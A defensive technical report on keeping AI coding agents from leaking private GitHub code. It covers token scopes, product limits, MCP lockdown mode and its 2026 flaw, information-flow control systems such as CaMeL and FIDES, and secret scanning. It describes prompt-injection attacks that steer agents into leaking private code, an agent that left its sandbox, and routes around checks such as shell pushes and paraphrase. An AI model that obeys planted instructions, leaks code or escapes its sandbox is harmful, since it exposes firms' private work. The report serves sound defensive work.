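Acme's agent can always read acme/web, because the repository is public. On GitHub, permission to write always includes permission to read, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. That leaves six combinations of access to the two repositories:

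| acme/billing | acme/web | Can billing code leak? | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Read | No | Answer a developer's questions about the website |
| No access | Write | No | Fix the page layout and reply to customers |
| Read | Read | No | Find the cause of the tax bug and tell the developer |
| Write | Read | No | Read the customer's complaint and fix the bug |
| Read | Write | Yes | Find the cause and explain it to the customer |
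| Write | Write | Yes | Fix the bug, explain it, and move code to acme/web |

The table assumes that the agent has no other credential, can't create gists or repositories, and can't make acme/billing public.

Billing code can leak only when one agent both reads acme/billing and writes to acme/web. Making acme/billing read-only stops the agent from damaging the billing code, but the agent can still read it and copy it into a comment on acme/web.

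Acme can prevent the leak by limiting either what the agent reads or where it writes. If Acme limits reads to acme/web, the agent never sees the billing code. If Acme limits writes to acme/billing, the agent can read the customer's complaint on acme/web and fix the rounding error in acme/billing, and a person then replies to the customer. Instructions planted in the complaint could still lead the agent to sabotage the billing code, but it couldn't post that code where the attacker could read it.

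If the job is split between two agents, as described earlier, one has the access in the fourth row of the table and the other has the access in the second. Neither kind of access allows a leak by itself, so only what the agents pass to each other needs further limits.

### What each kind of token allows

A user can create a personal access token in their account settings and give it to an agent. The older "classic" kind covers every repository the user can reach, across all organisations and the user's own account. The user can limit it only by choosing scopes, which are broad categories of permission. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the repo scope gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories. No scope lets an agent read private code without also letting it write. If the developer can write to both of Acme's repositories, a classic token that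 covers acme/billing always matches the last row of the table.

The public_repo scope covers only public repositories, so it keeps acme/billing out of reach. But it lets the agent write to all the developer's public repositories. The agent can also create new ones, according to Aprovan Labs' *Create an organization repository*, a copy of GitHub's instructions for programmers.

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, which the user can restrict to a single repository. Each token covers repositories belonging to one owner, either a user or an organisation, and grants the same permissions on all the selected repositories. One such token is enough for any of the four safe rows. For instance, to let the agent fix acme/billing without writing to acme/web, the developer selects only acme/billing and grants write access. Every fine-grained token can read all public repositories on GitHub, so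 the agent can still read acme/web and can still come across a hostile README in somebody else's project.

If the developer names Acme as the token's owner, the token can't create gists, because GitHub allows gist permission only when the user is the owner. It also doesn't cover the developer's personal account, where most of the PixelLeak repositories were. An older list of permissions from GitHub puts creating an organisation's repositories, forking them and changing their settings under "administration", so Acme should withhold that permission.

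Companies that run agents as a service usually use a GitHub App, an integration that an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The app obtains installation tokens, which expire after an hour. According to GitHub, the program requesting a token can restrict it to a list of up to 500 repositories and a reduced set of permissions. If the program lists no repositories, the token covers every repository where Acme installed the app, so a programmer who leaves out that field could give a triage agent access to acme/billing.

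The token that GitHub issues to a workflow run is also an installation token, limited to the workflow's own repository. It stops working when the job ends, according to GitHub.

Deploy keys are the narrowest credential. Each one works for a single repository and is read-only unless the person adding it chooses otherwise, according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*. They work over SSH, which lets an agent clone, and push if the key has write access, but not comment. Deploy keys never expire, though, and they keep working after the person who created them loses access to the repository.

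| Credential | Repositories the agent can reach | Create a public repository? | Create a gist? | Comment on a stranger's project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token, repo scope | All that the user can reach | Yes | With the gist scope | Yes |
| Classic token, public_repo scope | Public ones | Yes | With the gist scope | Yes |
| Fine-grained token owned by Acme | Selected ones, plus reading all public ones | In Acme, with administration permission | No | No |
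| App installation token | Those where Acme installed the app, or fewer | In Acme, with administration permission | No | Only if the stranger installed the app |
| Workflow token | The workflow's own | No | No | No |
| Deploy key | One | No | No | No |

The login that gh stores on a developer's machine resembles the first row, with the gist scope included.

### Limits built into Copilot and Claude Code

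Microsoft's training page *Agent execution limits and protections* states without qualification that Copilot's cloud agent can't access any repository except the one it is working in. That limit is only the default for read access, and an owner can widen it, so a firm should check whether one has.

The agent's pushes are also limited to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*. This keeps unreviewed code out of the main version, but a branch on acme/web is still public.

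The proxy for Claude Code on the web restricts pushes to one branch and limits which repositories a session can use. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, it blocks GitHub API requests to any repository not attached to the session. An agent that could reach GitHub only through this proxy couldn't comment on acme/web from a session with only acme/billing attached.

Several details weaken the limit:

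- Installing the Claude app on only some repositories doesn't keep a session out of the account's others, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic tells teams to restrict the account's access on GitHub instead.
- Anthropic describes the repository limit as applying to API requests and release downloads. Cloning "works normally", so Acme shouldn't count on the limit to keep a session from cloning acme/billing.
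- If the user puts their own GitHub token in the session's settings, it passes into the session unchanged. The agent can then use it directly, and the default network list includes GitHub's gist site.
- Turning off the session's network access doesn't turn off GitHub, which has a separate proxy.

A team might also try to stop pushes by forbidding the `git push` command. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* notes that this may not be enough, because the session has built-in GitHub tools as well as a command shell. According to Anthropic, firms that run sessions on their own machines have to configure the push rules themselves.

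One way to restrict the connected account is to create a machine user, a GitHub account used only for automation, and give it access to acme/billing but only read access to acme/web. The agent then can't access the developer's other projects. GitHub allows machine users but doesn't let programs register them.

On a developer's own computer, a sandbox can block writes even when the agent holds a valid token. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a user gives Claude Code a personal token and asks it to push a small script. The push fails because the sandbox's default policy allows reading from GitHub but blocks writing. The agent can't publish anything until the user changes that policy. Most of the other products here have more permissive defaults, so code can be exposed if the user forgets to restrict them.

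### Read-only and lockdown modes in GitHub's MCP server

GitHub's MCP server, which Invariant attacked, has a read-only mode that gives the agent only read operations. This prevents public writes through the server, but an agent with a command shell can still make them with gh or Git.

Its lockdown mode filters content by author instead. In public repositories, the agent sees only issues, comments and other content from users with push access. DevClass had found a similar filter crude in 2025. Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue in Invariant's demonstration. It doesn't restrict which private repositories the agent can read or where the agent can write, so it gives no protection against accidental leaks.

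GitHub suggests turning lockdown mode off for workflows that sort issues from the public, detect spam or plan work from users' reports. Those workflows process the most text from strangers and can't function without it. In Agentic Workflows, a maintainer who turns lockdown mode on must also supply an extra token. If the maintainer creates that token for all of Acme's repositories instead of just acme/web, the token gives the agent access to the private code that lockdown mode was meant to protect.

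Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested lockdown mode on GitHub's own public repository, where the tester was not a collaborator. With the mode off, the server returned the full text of an issue. With it on, the server returned an error because the tester's token couldn't look up whether the issue's author had push access. A second issue, whose author the tester believed had push access, produced the same error. Blocking everything is safer than letting everything through, but a developer who uses an agent to read about bugs in other people's libraries would probably switch the mode off.

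#### The 2026 flaw

In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) listed a flaw in lockdown mode that affected servers shared by several users. To decide whether to trust an author, the server checks GitHub for who can push to the repository. It ran these checks for every user with the token of whoever had logged in first, until someone restarted it.

Suppose Ana logs in to a shared server before Ben. The server then judges what Ben's agent may read according to what Ana can see. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces the advisory, which gives three consequences:

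- The server treated Ana as the current user when it checked whether a piece of content was the user's own.
- If Ana and Ben had different access to a repository, the server could get its privacy setting or its list of trusted authors wrong. A stranger's text could then reach Ben's agent unfiltered.
- If Ana's token expired, the check failed with an error for everyone.

The flaw existed from version 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2, according to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Docker's page rates it medium severity and lists no known exploits. The security firm Aikido records a separate flaw, fixed in version 1.0.3, in which faulty checks could also let strangers' text past the filter.

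Neither record describes a way to open repositories that a user's token didn't cover. If Ben's token had covered only acme/web, his agent could still have read hostile text, but it could not have leaked the billing code because it would not have had access to it. The filter is useful alongside a narrow token but is a poor replacement for one.

### Invariant's one-repository rule

A token fixes the agent's access before it starts. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner proposed a rule that fixes it during the session. A program between the agent and the MCP server blocks a request if all of these are true:

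1. The request acts on a repository.
2. An earlier request in the same session also acted on a repository.
3. The two repositories have different names or different owners.

Under a limit of one repository per session, the agent can use only the first repository it touches. In the Pac-Man demonstration, Claude first read the issues on the public game, including the planted one. The limit would have blocked its next step, reading a private repository, so it would have had no private data to leak.

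The rule also guards against accidental leaks. If the agent starts in acme/billing, it can't open a pull request on acme/web, even if the developer asks for one. The developer can use one broad token for different repositories in different sessions, which is more convenient than creating a token for each repository.

But the rule is stricter than secrecy requires. It restricts reading and writing equally, whether or not a repository is public. An agent that reads the customer's complaint on acme/web can't then fix the error in acme/billing, although the permission table shows that doing both is safe if the agent can't write to acme/web. Rules that depend on what the agent has already read can be more selective.

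The rule also can't check every write, because a gist has no repository name and a push from a command shell doesn't pass through the MCP server. In Invariant's version, the administrator lists which operations count as repository actions, and the rule doesn't check any operation left off that list. The researchers, whose firm sold the program that enforces the rule, report no trial of it on ordinary work.

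### What an organisation can forbid

If Acme bans its members from creating public repositories, the ban covers only Acme's own repositories, not those a developer's agent creates under the developer's personal account.

Acme can also forbid forks of its private repositories. This reduces the number of copies in personal accounts, where Acme has less control over them. It does little to prevent public leaks directly, because a fork of acme/billing would be private anyway.

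Acme can do more by setting rules about tokens, such as refusing classic tokens and requiring an administrator to approve each fine-grained one. According to GitHub, a fine-grained token can read only public material until it is approved. An administrator could reject a request that combines acme/billing with write access to acme/web. However, a ban on classic personal tokens doesn't remove the login that gh obtains through a browser, because that login is an OAuth token. A classic token that can no longer open acme/billing can also publish a local clone of it under the developer's account.

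According to GitHub, enterprise owners can choose the organisations and repositories where Copilot's cloud agent is available, and organisation owners can restrict it further.

The strictest option is Enterprise Managed Users, in which the company creates and controls its employees' GitHub accounts. These accounts can't create public repositories or gists, and can't push to or comment on projects outside the enterprise. An agent with only such an account couldn't have used the PixelLeak workaround. But the enterprise can't host public repositories, so Acme would have to keep acme/web elsewhere and give someone a separate account to maintain it. If a developer signs in to both accounts on one machine, the agent may be able to use both.

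### What can still leak

#### Private material in a public repository

A public repository can contain private information. GitHub lets outsiders report security holes privately to a project's maintainers, who can discuss a fix in a draft advisory before announcing it. An agent limited to acme/web might read such a report and describe the hole in a public pull request before anyone has fixed it. Acme can prevent this by denying the agent permission to read security reports, but an agent assigned to fix the hole needs the details.

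The repository's workflows may also hold credentials with wider access than the agent's own token. Suppose acme/web stores a token that lets its triage workflow read acme/billing. An agent that can edit workflow files could add a job that uses the stored token to print billing code in a public log, even if the agent's own token doesn't cover acme/billing.

GitHub says workflow files can expose a token with different permissions. But its ready-made link for creating a token to update code and open pull requests includes permission to edit workflow files, which GitHub advises users to remove if they don't need it. Other safeguards limit when workflows run. Microsoft says workflows triggered by Copilot's pull requests wait for approval from someone with write access, and GitHub says most events caused by a workflow's own token don't start further workflows.

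A private repository can hold credentials too. If someone has committed a GitHub token to acme/billing, an agent with access to that repository can find the token and use whatever access it gives.

#### Other logins on the developer's machine

A developer might give the MCP server a token limited to acme/web but leave gh signed in on the same computer. An agent with shell access can then use gh to read acme/billing or create a public repository.

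OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lets users give their agents separate GitHub identities. But OpenClaw cautions that separate identities don't isolate programs from one another. A program with unrestricted access to the machine can read any login saved under the same operating-system account. OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine or a separate operating-system account for users who need isolation.

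Splitting the job between two agents has the same problem. If both run under the developer's account, the public agent can open the private agent's clone of acme/billing on disk, and restricting their GitHub tokens does not prevent this.

#### Material passed between sessions

Limiting each session to one repository doesn't stop an agent from carrying private information into a later session. An agent might save notes about the tax calculation to a memory file at the end of a session on acme/billing. The next day, it loads the notes in a session on acme/web and quotes them in a pull request. Invariant's rule would allow both sessions because each used only one repository. To prevent this leak, Acme would have to keep separate memory files, as well as separate tokens, for private and public work.

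People can also publish a session themselves. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, a Claude Code web session is either private or visible to anyone logged in to claude.ai. Anthropic warns that sessions may contain code from private repositories, but by default these plans don't check whether a viewer has access to the repository. A developer who shares a session to show a colleague a billing fix also makes its contents available to many other people.

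### The cost to tasks that span repositories

Limiting an agent to certain repositories slows routine work, as the tax bug shows. A triage agent limited to acme/web can find that the checkout total is wrong, but not why. It has to hand the problem to a person, who starts another session on acme/billing and later writes the public explanation, which may take an extra ten minutes for one bug. For a firm that updates a shared library in fifty repositories every week, a separate approval for each would make using an agent pointless.

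Even then, the firm could often give one agent access to all fifty repositories if they were all private. The agent might copy code from one into another and expose it to the wrong colleagues, but not to the public. Separating private repositories from public ones lets the agent do more useful work than limiting it to one repository at a time.

App tokens make this fairly practical, because a program can request a one-hour token for the right repositories at the start of each task. Someone still has to write that program and decide which repositories each task needs. Creating fine-grained tokens by hand is more tedious, and GitHub limits each user to 50 of them.

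Open-source contributors and contractors have a harder time limiting an agent to certain repositories. Four years after GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, developers still can't use them to contribute to a public project where they aren't members. An agent that fixes a bug in someone else's library needs a classic token or something equally broad to open the pull request, and that credential may also give it access to the developer's private repositories at work.

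A contractor who joins Acme's project as an outside collaborator can reach it with only one type of personal token, the classic one. If the contractor has two other clients, the same token also covers those clients' private repositories. Acme can't limit the token to one client, so an agent using it could paste another firm's code into acme/web. GitHub plans to close both gaps but gives no date. Until then, a contractor can separate clients by using a different account for each, or by giving the agent a deploy key and opening the pull requests by hand.

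## Can a system decide what an agent may publish from what it has read?

A repository limit stays the same throughout a session. Information-flow control lets the agent read more widely, but restricts where it can write based on what it has read. With one token for both repositories, Acme's agent could comment on acme/web until it opened a file in acme/billing.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data that reaches the agent, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each action. Ordinary software does the checking, so a cleverly worded issue can't make it allow an exception.

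### The label rule

A system could label every text the agent reads as public or private, and treat anything the agent writes as private if any private text influenced it. It would then block writes of private text to public destinations and allow all other writes.

A second label records whether the text could contain an attacker's instructions. Text from strangers is untrusted, and so is anything it influences. With a single running label for the whole session, the tax bug goes like this:

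| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for an answer to the customer's issue | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| The agent reads the issue on acme/web | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
| The agent reads the rounding function in acme/billing | Private, trusted | Private, untrusted |
| The agent tries to comment on acme/web | The system blocks the comment | Private, untrusted |

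The block doesn't depend on what the comment contains, so disguising the text wouldn't get around it. Limits on destinations alone lack this advantage. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested such limits on coding agents, and two attacks still got an encoded secret out through a permitted channel.

Two labels can't tell one private repository from another. More detailed labels list the people who may read each item. If Ana and Ben can read one file, and Ben and Chloe can read another, only Ben may read text derived from both:

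{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}

The system then allows a write only if everyone who can read the destination is on the resulting list. This would stop a contractor's agent from pasting one client's code into another client's private repository, which the public/private rule would allow.

### Harmless tasks that the rule blocks

Suppose Acme has already released the fix. The developer asks the agent to look up the version number in acme/billing, then post "This is fixed, thank you for reporting it" on acme/web. The comment reveals no private code, but the system blocks it because it marked the session private when the agent opened acme/billing. The system would also stop the agent from correcting a spelling mistake on acme/web later in the session. In *APPA* (2026), a design of this kind, labels can only become more restrictive during a run. The model can help choose a way around a block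 but can't authorise it.

Sessions can become private sooner than a developer would expect. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, if a search across repositories finds one private match, the server labels the whole result private. It also labels the user's own profile private, because the profile includes a count of the user's private repositories. An agent that looks up its own username, reads a public issue and tries to answer it would therefore break the rule without having seen any private code.

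Untrusted text causes a different kind of false alarm. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) proposes a rule to stop planted text from directing the agent. The rule allows "consequential" actions, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced them. If Acme counted a push to acme/billing as consequential, its agent couldn't push a fix for the rounding error after reading the customer's complaint, even though the fix would stay private.

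### A looser rule, and the accidents it allows

The policy that Microsoft describes for coding agents blocks a public post when the session is both private and untrusted, which is the combination Invariant's attack needed. Microsoft's post also includes a sample policy for Teams messages that allows any message from a trusted session, even to people who couldn't read the original material.

Costa and colleagues reason that without untrusted text there is no attacker, so any disclosure can be "assumed to be intentional". The PixelLeak screenshots show why that assumption is risky. Glow's test agent was working in a private repository, and GitHub labels files there as trusted because only collaborators can change them. Unless the agent also read something from outside, its session was private and trusted, and the looser rule would have let it publish the screenshots.

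The same rule would catch the pull request that quotes forty lines of acme/billing. To write it, the agent has to read acme/web's code, which GitHub labels untrusted because outsiders can contribute to a public repository. The session then counts as both private and untrusted, even though nobody attacked it. A firm worried about accidents needs the stricter rule, which blocks publishing private material whether or not the session is trusted.

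### One label for the session, or one for each value?

*AgentKernel* (2026) calls session-wide labels sound but unusable, because one untrusted web page can affect everything in the session. It instead labels each item in the agent's memory separately. This lets the agent do more but can miss a leak if an attacker's text makes it hard to tell which sources an item came from.

GitHub chose to attach a single label to each result its server returns, even when the result is a list of issues from several repositories. Once the items are in the agent's context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. A "public" label on one item would be little help in judging whether a comment the agent wrote after reading them all contains private content.

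Labelling values separately works better if the model that plans the task never sees the private or untrusted text. CaMeL and FIDES both keep such text from the planner, using an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. The planner can use tools, while a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and has no tools. The planner refers to that text only by name.

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Its planner sees the user's request and writes the entire plan in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For the tax bug, the plan might be:

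```
issue = read_issue("acme/web", 412)
code  = read_files("acme/billing", "tax/")
reply = ask_quarantined_model("Explain the cause", issue, code)
post_comment("acme/web", 412, reply)
```

A program called the interpreter runs the plan. It tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Here `reply` comes from `issue` and `code`, so only people with access to acme/billing may read it. The interpreter runs a short policy function that compares those readers with the readers of acme/web, and refuses to post the comment.

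If the last line posted "Thanks, we're looking into it", the system would allow the comment. The planner wrote those words without seeing any private code, so they carry no private tag. A session-wide label would have blocked the comment.

The tags also fix a weakness in Willison's original design. A planted instruction couldn't change the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address where the plan expected a colleague's. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's interpreter can refuse to send anything to that address, or ask the user first, because the address came from an untrusted email.

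Fixing the plan in advance is awkward for programming. A developer looking for a bug usually decides which file to open next after reading the last one, but CaMeL's planner can't read either file. Nikolaou and colleagues check the fixed plan against security rules before any step runs, and have the planner repair it if the check fails. This avoids running a task that would fail at the last step, but the planner still can't read the code.

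Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that contacts a website a secret number of times. Anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the visits. Errors and timing can reveal information in similar ways.

### FIDES: the planner can look, at a price

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the session's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do one of three things:

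- It can pass the variable to another tool without opening it.
- It can ask the quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, with the labels of everything used to produce it.
- It can open the variable. The session then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

The planner can also require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Acme could allow such an answer about acme/billing to influence a public comment. For example, the agent could ask whether the latest version contains the fix, then tell the customer. If Acme also limits the number of questions, this gives much the same protection as passing "fixed" or "not fixed" between two separate agents.

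| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A model that writes the whole plan before any tool runs | A model that chooses one step at a time |
| Who reads untrusted text | A quarantined model | A quarantined model, or the planner if it opens the variable |
| Where the labels are | On each value, in the interpreter | On each message, variable and tool call, in the software around the planner |
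| What can still leak | Information in loops, errors and timing | Information in the agent's choice of actions, and in timing |

FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", meaning that private data can't flow directly into a public write. Someone who watches which tools the agent uses might still infer something about the private data that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would forbid almost any public write after a private read.

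Both guarantees depend on correct labels and on tools that work as described. FIDES can also use far more computing. In tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a FIDES-style version added 29.6 times the tokens of an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style one. The FIDES version sent the planner the full history at every step.

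### How well do they work?

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, whose tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. AgentDojo itself counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers judged on inspection that these weren't real. A simpler agent with one label for the whole session also stopped every attack. The difference was in how many ordinary tasks each could finish when nobody was attacking:

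| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the session | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks on average than the agent with one label, and the gap grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. However, text in these tests was hidden only because it was untrusted, not because it was private. Fields were also labelled untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used them, and a real firm wouldn't have that information.

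Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but later reruns found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished 29 of 97 harmless tasks, or 30%. In *Kairos* (2026), it finished 38% or 40%, depending on the model, and let through less than half a percent of attacks. Both reruns were done by researchers presenting rival systems, and SecureClaw's used an adapted version of the code, so CaMeL may do better when its own developers configure it.

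When a step is blocked, the system could ask a person to approve it, so the task may still be finished. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, one that used a single label for the session finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

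The same researchers tested Prudentia on a simulated GitLab site with planted instructions in the issues. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of the 48 tests, depending on the model, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also finished at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model and needed no approvals. But each task only required posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading the planted text. The tests enforced no rule about private data, so they don't show how the method would handle Acme's tax bug.

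### Labels in coding tools

Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, which users turn on with the FIDES_IFC setting. Copilot keeps one label for the session, updates it after each result and checks it before later calls. If a call breaks the policy, Copilot can show the user a warning. Microsoft uses Invariant's attack as its example of what the checks prevent, but gives no measured rates. The checks cover selected tools in GitHub's MCP server and no other MCP servers. Microsoft also includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for companies that build their own agents.

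GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost attack, already labels data from private repositories. GitHub Next says the system tracks where that data goes but doesn't yet stop it from reaching unauthorised places. With enforcement on, the agent's session would have become private when it read testlocal's README, and the system could have rejected the public comment without judging its wording.

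### Where labels get lost

#### Shells and files

A coding agent does much of its work in a command shell, where GitHub's server isn't involved. If the agent opens a file from a local clone of acme/billing, the text has no label from GitHub. It still has none if the agent copies the file into its clone of acme/web and commits it.

Some systems therefore attach labels at a lower level. *Tether* (2026) labels individual files and has rules for reading, writing, copying and joining them. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats a Git push as a write to a specific remote, and an agent needs more than permission to use the repository to push secret material there. But *Agent libOS* controls only the Git commands that pass through it, so any other program the agent is allowed to run can call Git with the user's full access.

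#### Paraphrases and memory

An agent can leak private code by describing a function without quoting it, or by saving notes in one session and using them in another. Session labels restrict paraphrases as well as quotations, because they apply to everything the agent writes, on the assumption that everything it has read influences all of it. They restrict what the agent writes from saved notes only if the memory file keeps the label of the session that produced it.

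*Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs these less direct routes from records of what an agent did. Across 400 test scenarios, the tool detected more of them than a FIDES-style system. Because it examines the records afterwards, it could help Acme investigate a leak but not prevent one.

#### Changes in visibility

GitHub's labels show only that something is private. The software that checks the labels looks up who can read the repository when the agent tries to write, so it can account for recent changes in access but not later ones. For example, an agent might correctly put customer records in a private repository that somebody makes public a month later. An organisation can reduce this risk by turning off members' ability to change repository visibility, a setting GitHub lists in its security guidance.

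GitHub labels secret gists as private, which is sensible when an agent reads one, but the system should treat them as public when an agent writes one.

### Who decides what can be made public?

The customer on acme/web may still need an explanation. "We rounded the tax on each item before adding them up" comes from private code, so the strict rule blocks it along with the function itself. Labels record where a text came from, not whether Acme would mind publishing it. Publishing the explanation requires declassification, a deliberate decision to send material labelled private to a public destination.

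Kolluri and colleagues considered letting a user declassify a piece of data once for the rest of the session. They left this out because whether disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, and they ask for approval of each call instead. But people who see many approval requests stop reading them.

The agent's own model shouldn't make the decision, because an attacker may already be steering it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that whatever declassifies data must be outside the model and hard to manipulate, and suggests permissions tied to particular values. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has a separate model decide, which sees only the proposed text and the private records that may have influenced it. That model can allow a harmless sentence that the label rule would block, but it can make mistakes.

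### Which accidental leaks would the strict rule stop?

| Accident | Would the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Quoting acme/billing in a pull request on acme/web | Yes, if the host reports both repositories' visibility correctly |
| Describing an unpublished security report in a public pull request | Yes, if the report has its own label |
| Pushing a clone of acme/billing to acme/web | Only if the checks cover Git and know where the clone came from |
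| Posting private code in a secret gist | Only if the system treats secret gists as public destinations |
| Committing a key found on the agent's machine | Only if someone has labelled the key private |
| Publishing screenshots of a private application | Only if the screenshots have a label and the checks cover new repositories |

GitHub's labels mark unpublished security reports and draft releases as private even in a public repository, where a repository limit doesn't help.

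To catch the PixelLeak screenshots, the system would have to treat a picture of a running program as something that can contain private data, even though the picture didn't come from GitHub. It would also have to detect that the agent's new repository was public. Copilot's current checks would probably miss such an upload if the agent used gh, because they cover tools in the MCP server. In the NanoGPT case, the agent had left its sandbox before it opened the pull request, so checks inside the sandbox might never have applied to the request.

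## Can checking an agent's text and code against the private code stop leaks?

Labels can get lost when an agent copies a file in a command shell, and they block harmless comments along with harmful ones. Before a comment, commit or pull request goes out, a content check compares the finished text with what Acme wants to keep private and holds it if the two match. This works whatever route the private text took through the session, as long as it is still recognisable at the end.

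The simplest checks detect only passwords and keys. More complex ones can detect copied passages, reworked code or, less reliably, the same logic written another way.

### Secret scanning looks for keys, not code

Many services issue keys in a fixed format. A key for the email service SendGrid, for example, starts with "SG." and continues with 22 characters and then 43 more. A secret scanner searches text for known patterns like this one, and often also for long strings that look random.

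GitHub's push protection uses these patterns to stop a secret before it reaches a repository. It covers command-line pushes, commits and uploads through the website, and REST API requests, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*. In August 2025 GitHub extended it to its remote MCP server, which GitHub hosts. The server scans everything an agent submits through it to a public repository and blocks the request if it finds a secret. The user gets an explanation and, in most cases, a link that lets them publish anyway.

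According to GitHub's documentation, this protection is now on by default for public repositories and for private ones covered by GitHub Advanced Security. It applies to any action taken through the server, such as opening an issue. The August release also gave agents tools for gists, but GitHub describes the scanning only for repositories, so it is unclear whether gists are scanned too.

None of this looks for proprietary code. GitHub said at the launch that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The feature would have let through the salary in Invariant's demonstration and the README in GitLost, because neither contains a key.

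Push protection also has gaps for keys, which GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists:

- It blocks only the most identifiable patterns, to keep false alarms low.
- If a credential has two parts, such as an Amazon access key and its secret, both must be in the same file.
- It can run out of time on a large push, and it skips any push to a public repository over 50 MB.

If the 4,000 commits mistakenly pushed from acme/billing to acme/web total less than 50 MB, and the old payment key is in a supported format, push protection could block the whole push, including the pricing rules. A larger push would go through unscanned.

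GitHub adds formats to the list over time. It began blocking three kinds of Cloudflare credential by default only in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026).

A scanner can miss a key even when it has a rule for that key's format. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a settings file or a function call. One scanner caught more than 99% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Five of its rules mishandled the end of the key, and about 1 in 64 real keys of one common format would trigger the fault. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepts only certain characters after a key, which made it miss six of the nine types it could otherwise detect. Mishra wrote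 the scanner with the hyphen problem, so at least that result doesn't favor Mishra's own tool.

Results can be much worse on real leaks. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 credentials exposed by web applications. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, was right in 90% of its reports but found only 37% of the credentials. Web pages are harder to scan than ordinary source files, so the 37% figure may not apply to commits.

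Other GitHub features work earlier or later than the block. According to GitHub (2026), agents have been able to scan their changes before committing them since March 2026, but only if the developer asks and the repository has GitHub Secret Protection. In July, GitHub (2026) began previewing "public monitoring", which searches everything public on the site for an enterprise's keys. It attributes a key to Acme if the person who committed it belongs to Acme's enterprise account or used an email address at Acme's domain. This could alert Acme to a key in a developer's personal repository, but only after the key is public.

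### Fingerprints of the private code

Acme can recognise its own code only with a check built from acme/billing. A checksum of each file would catch an exact copy of the whole file but miss a copy with even one character changed. It would also miss most accidental leaks, because they contain only part of a file.

The usual method for partial copies dates from 2003. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, reduce a document to a small set of numbers called fingerprints:

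1. Remove differences that don't matter, such as spaces and capital letters.
2. Take every overlapping substring of *k* characters.
3. Turn each substring into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same text.
4. Look at the numbers *w* at a time, moving along by one, and keep the smallest in each group.

Suppose acme/billing contains `round(tax * qty)`, *k* is 5 and *w* is 4. Without spaces, the code has ten substrings. With made-up hashes, they are:

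```
round  ound(  und(t  nd(ta  d(tax  (tax*  tax*q  ax*qt  x*qty  *qty)
 62     17     85     40     71     29     93     54     38     66
```

The first group is 62, 17, 85 and 40, so the program keeps 17. It keeps 17 again from the second group, 29 from each of the next four, and 38 from the last. The fingerprints are 17, 29 and 38.

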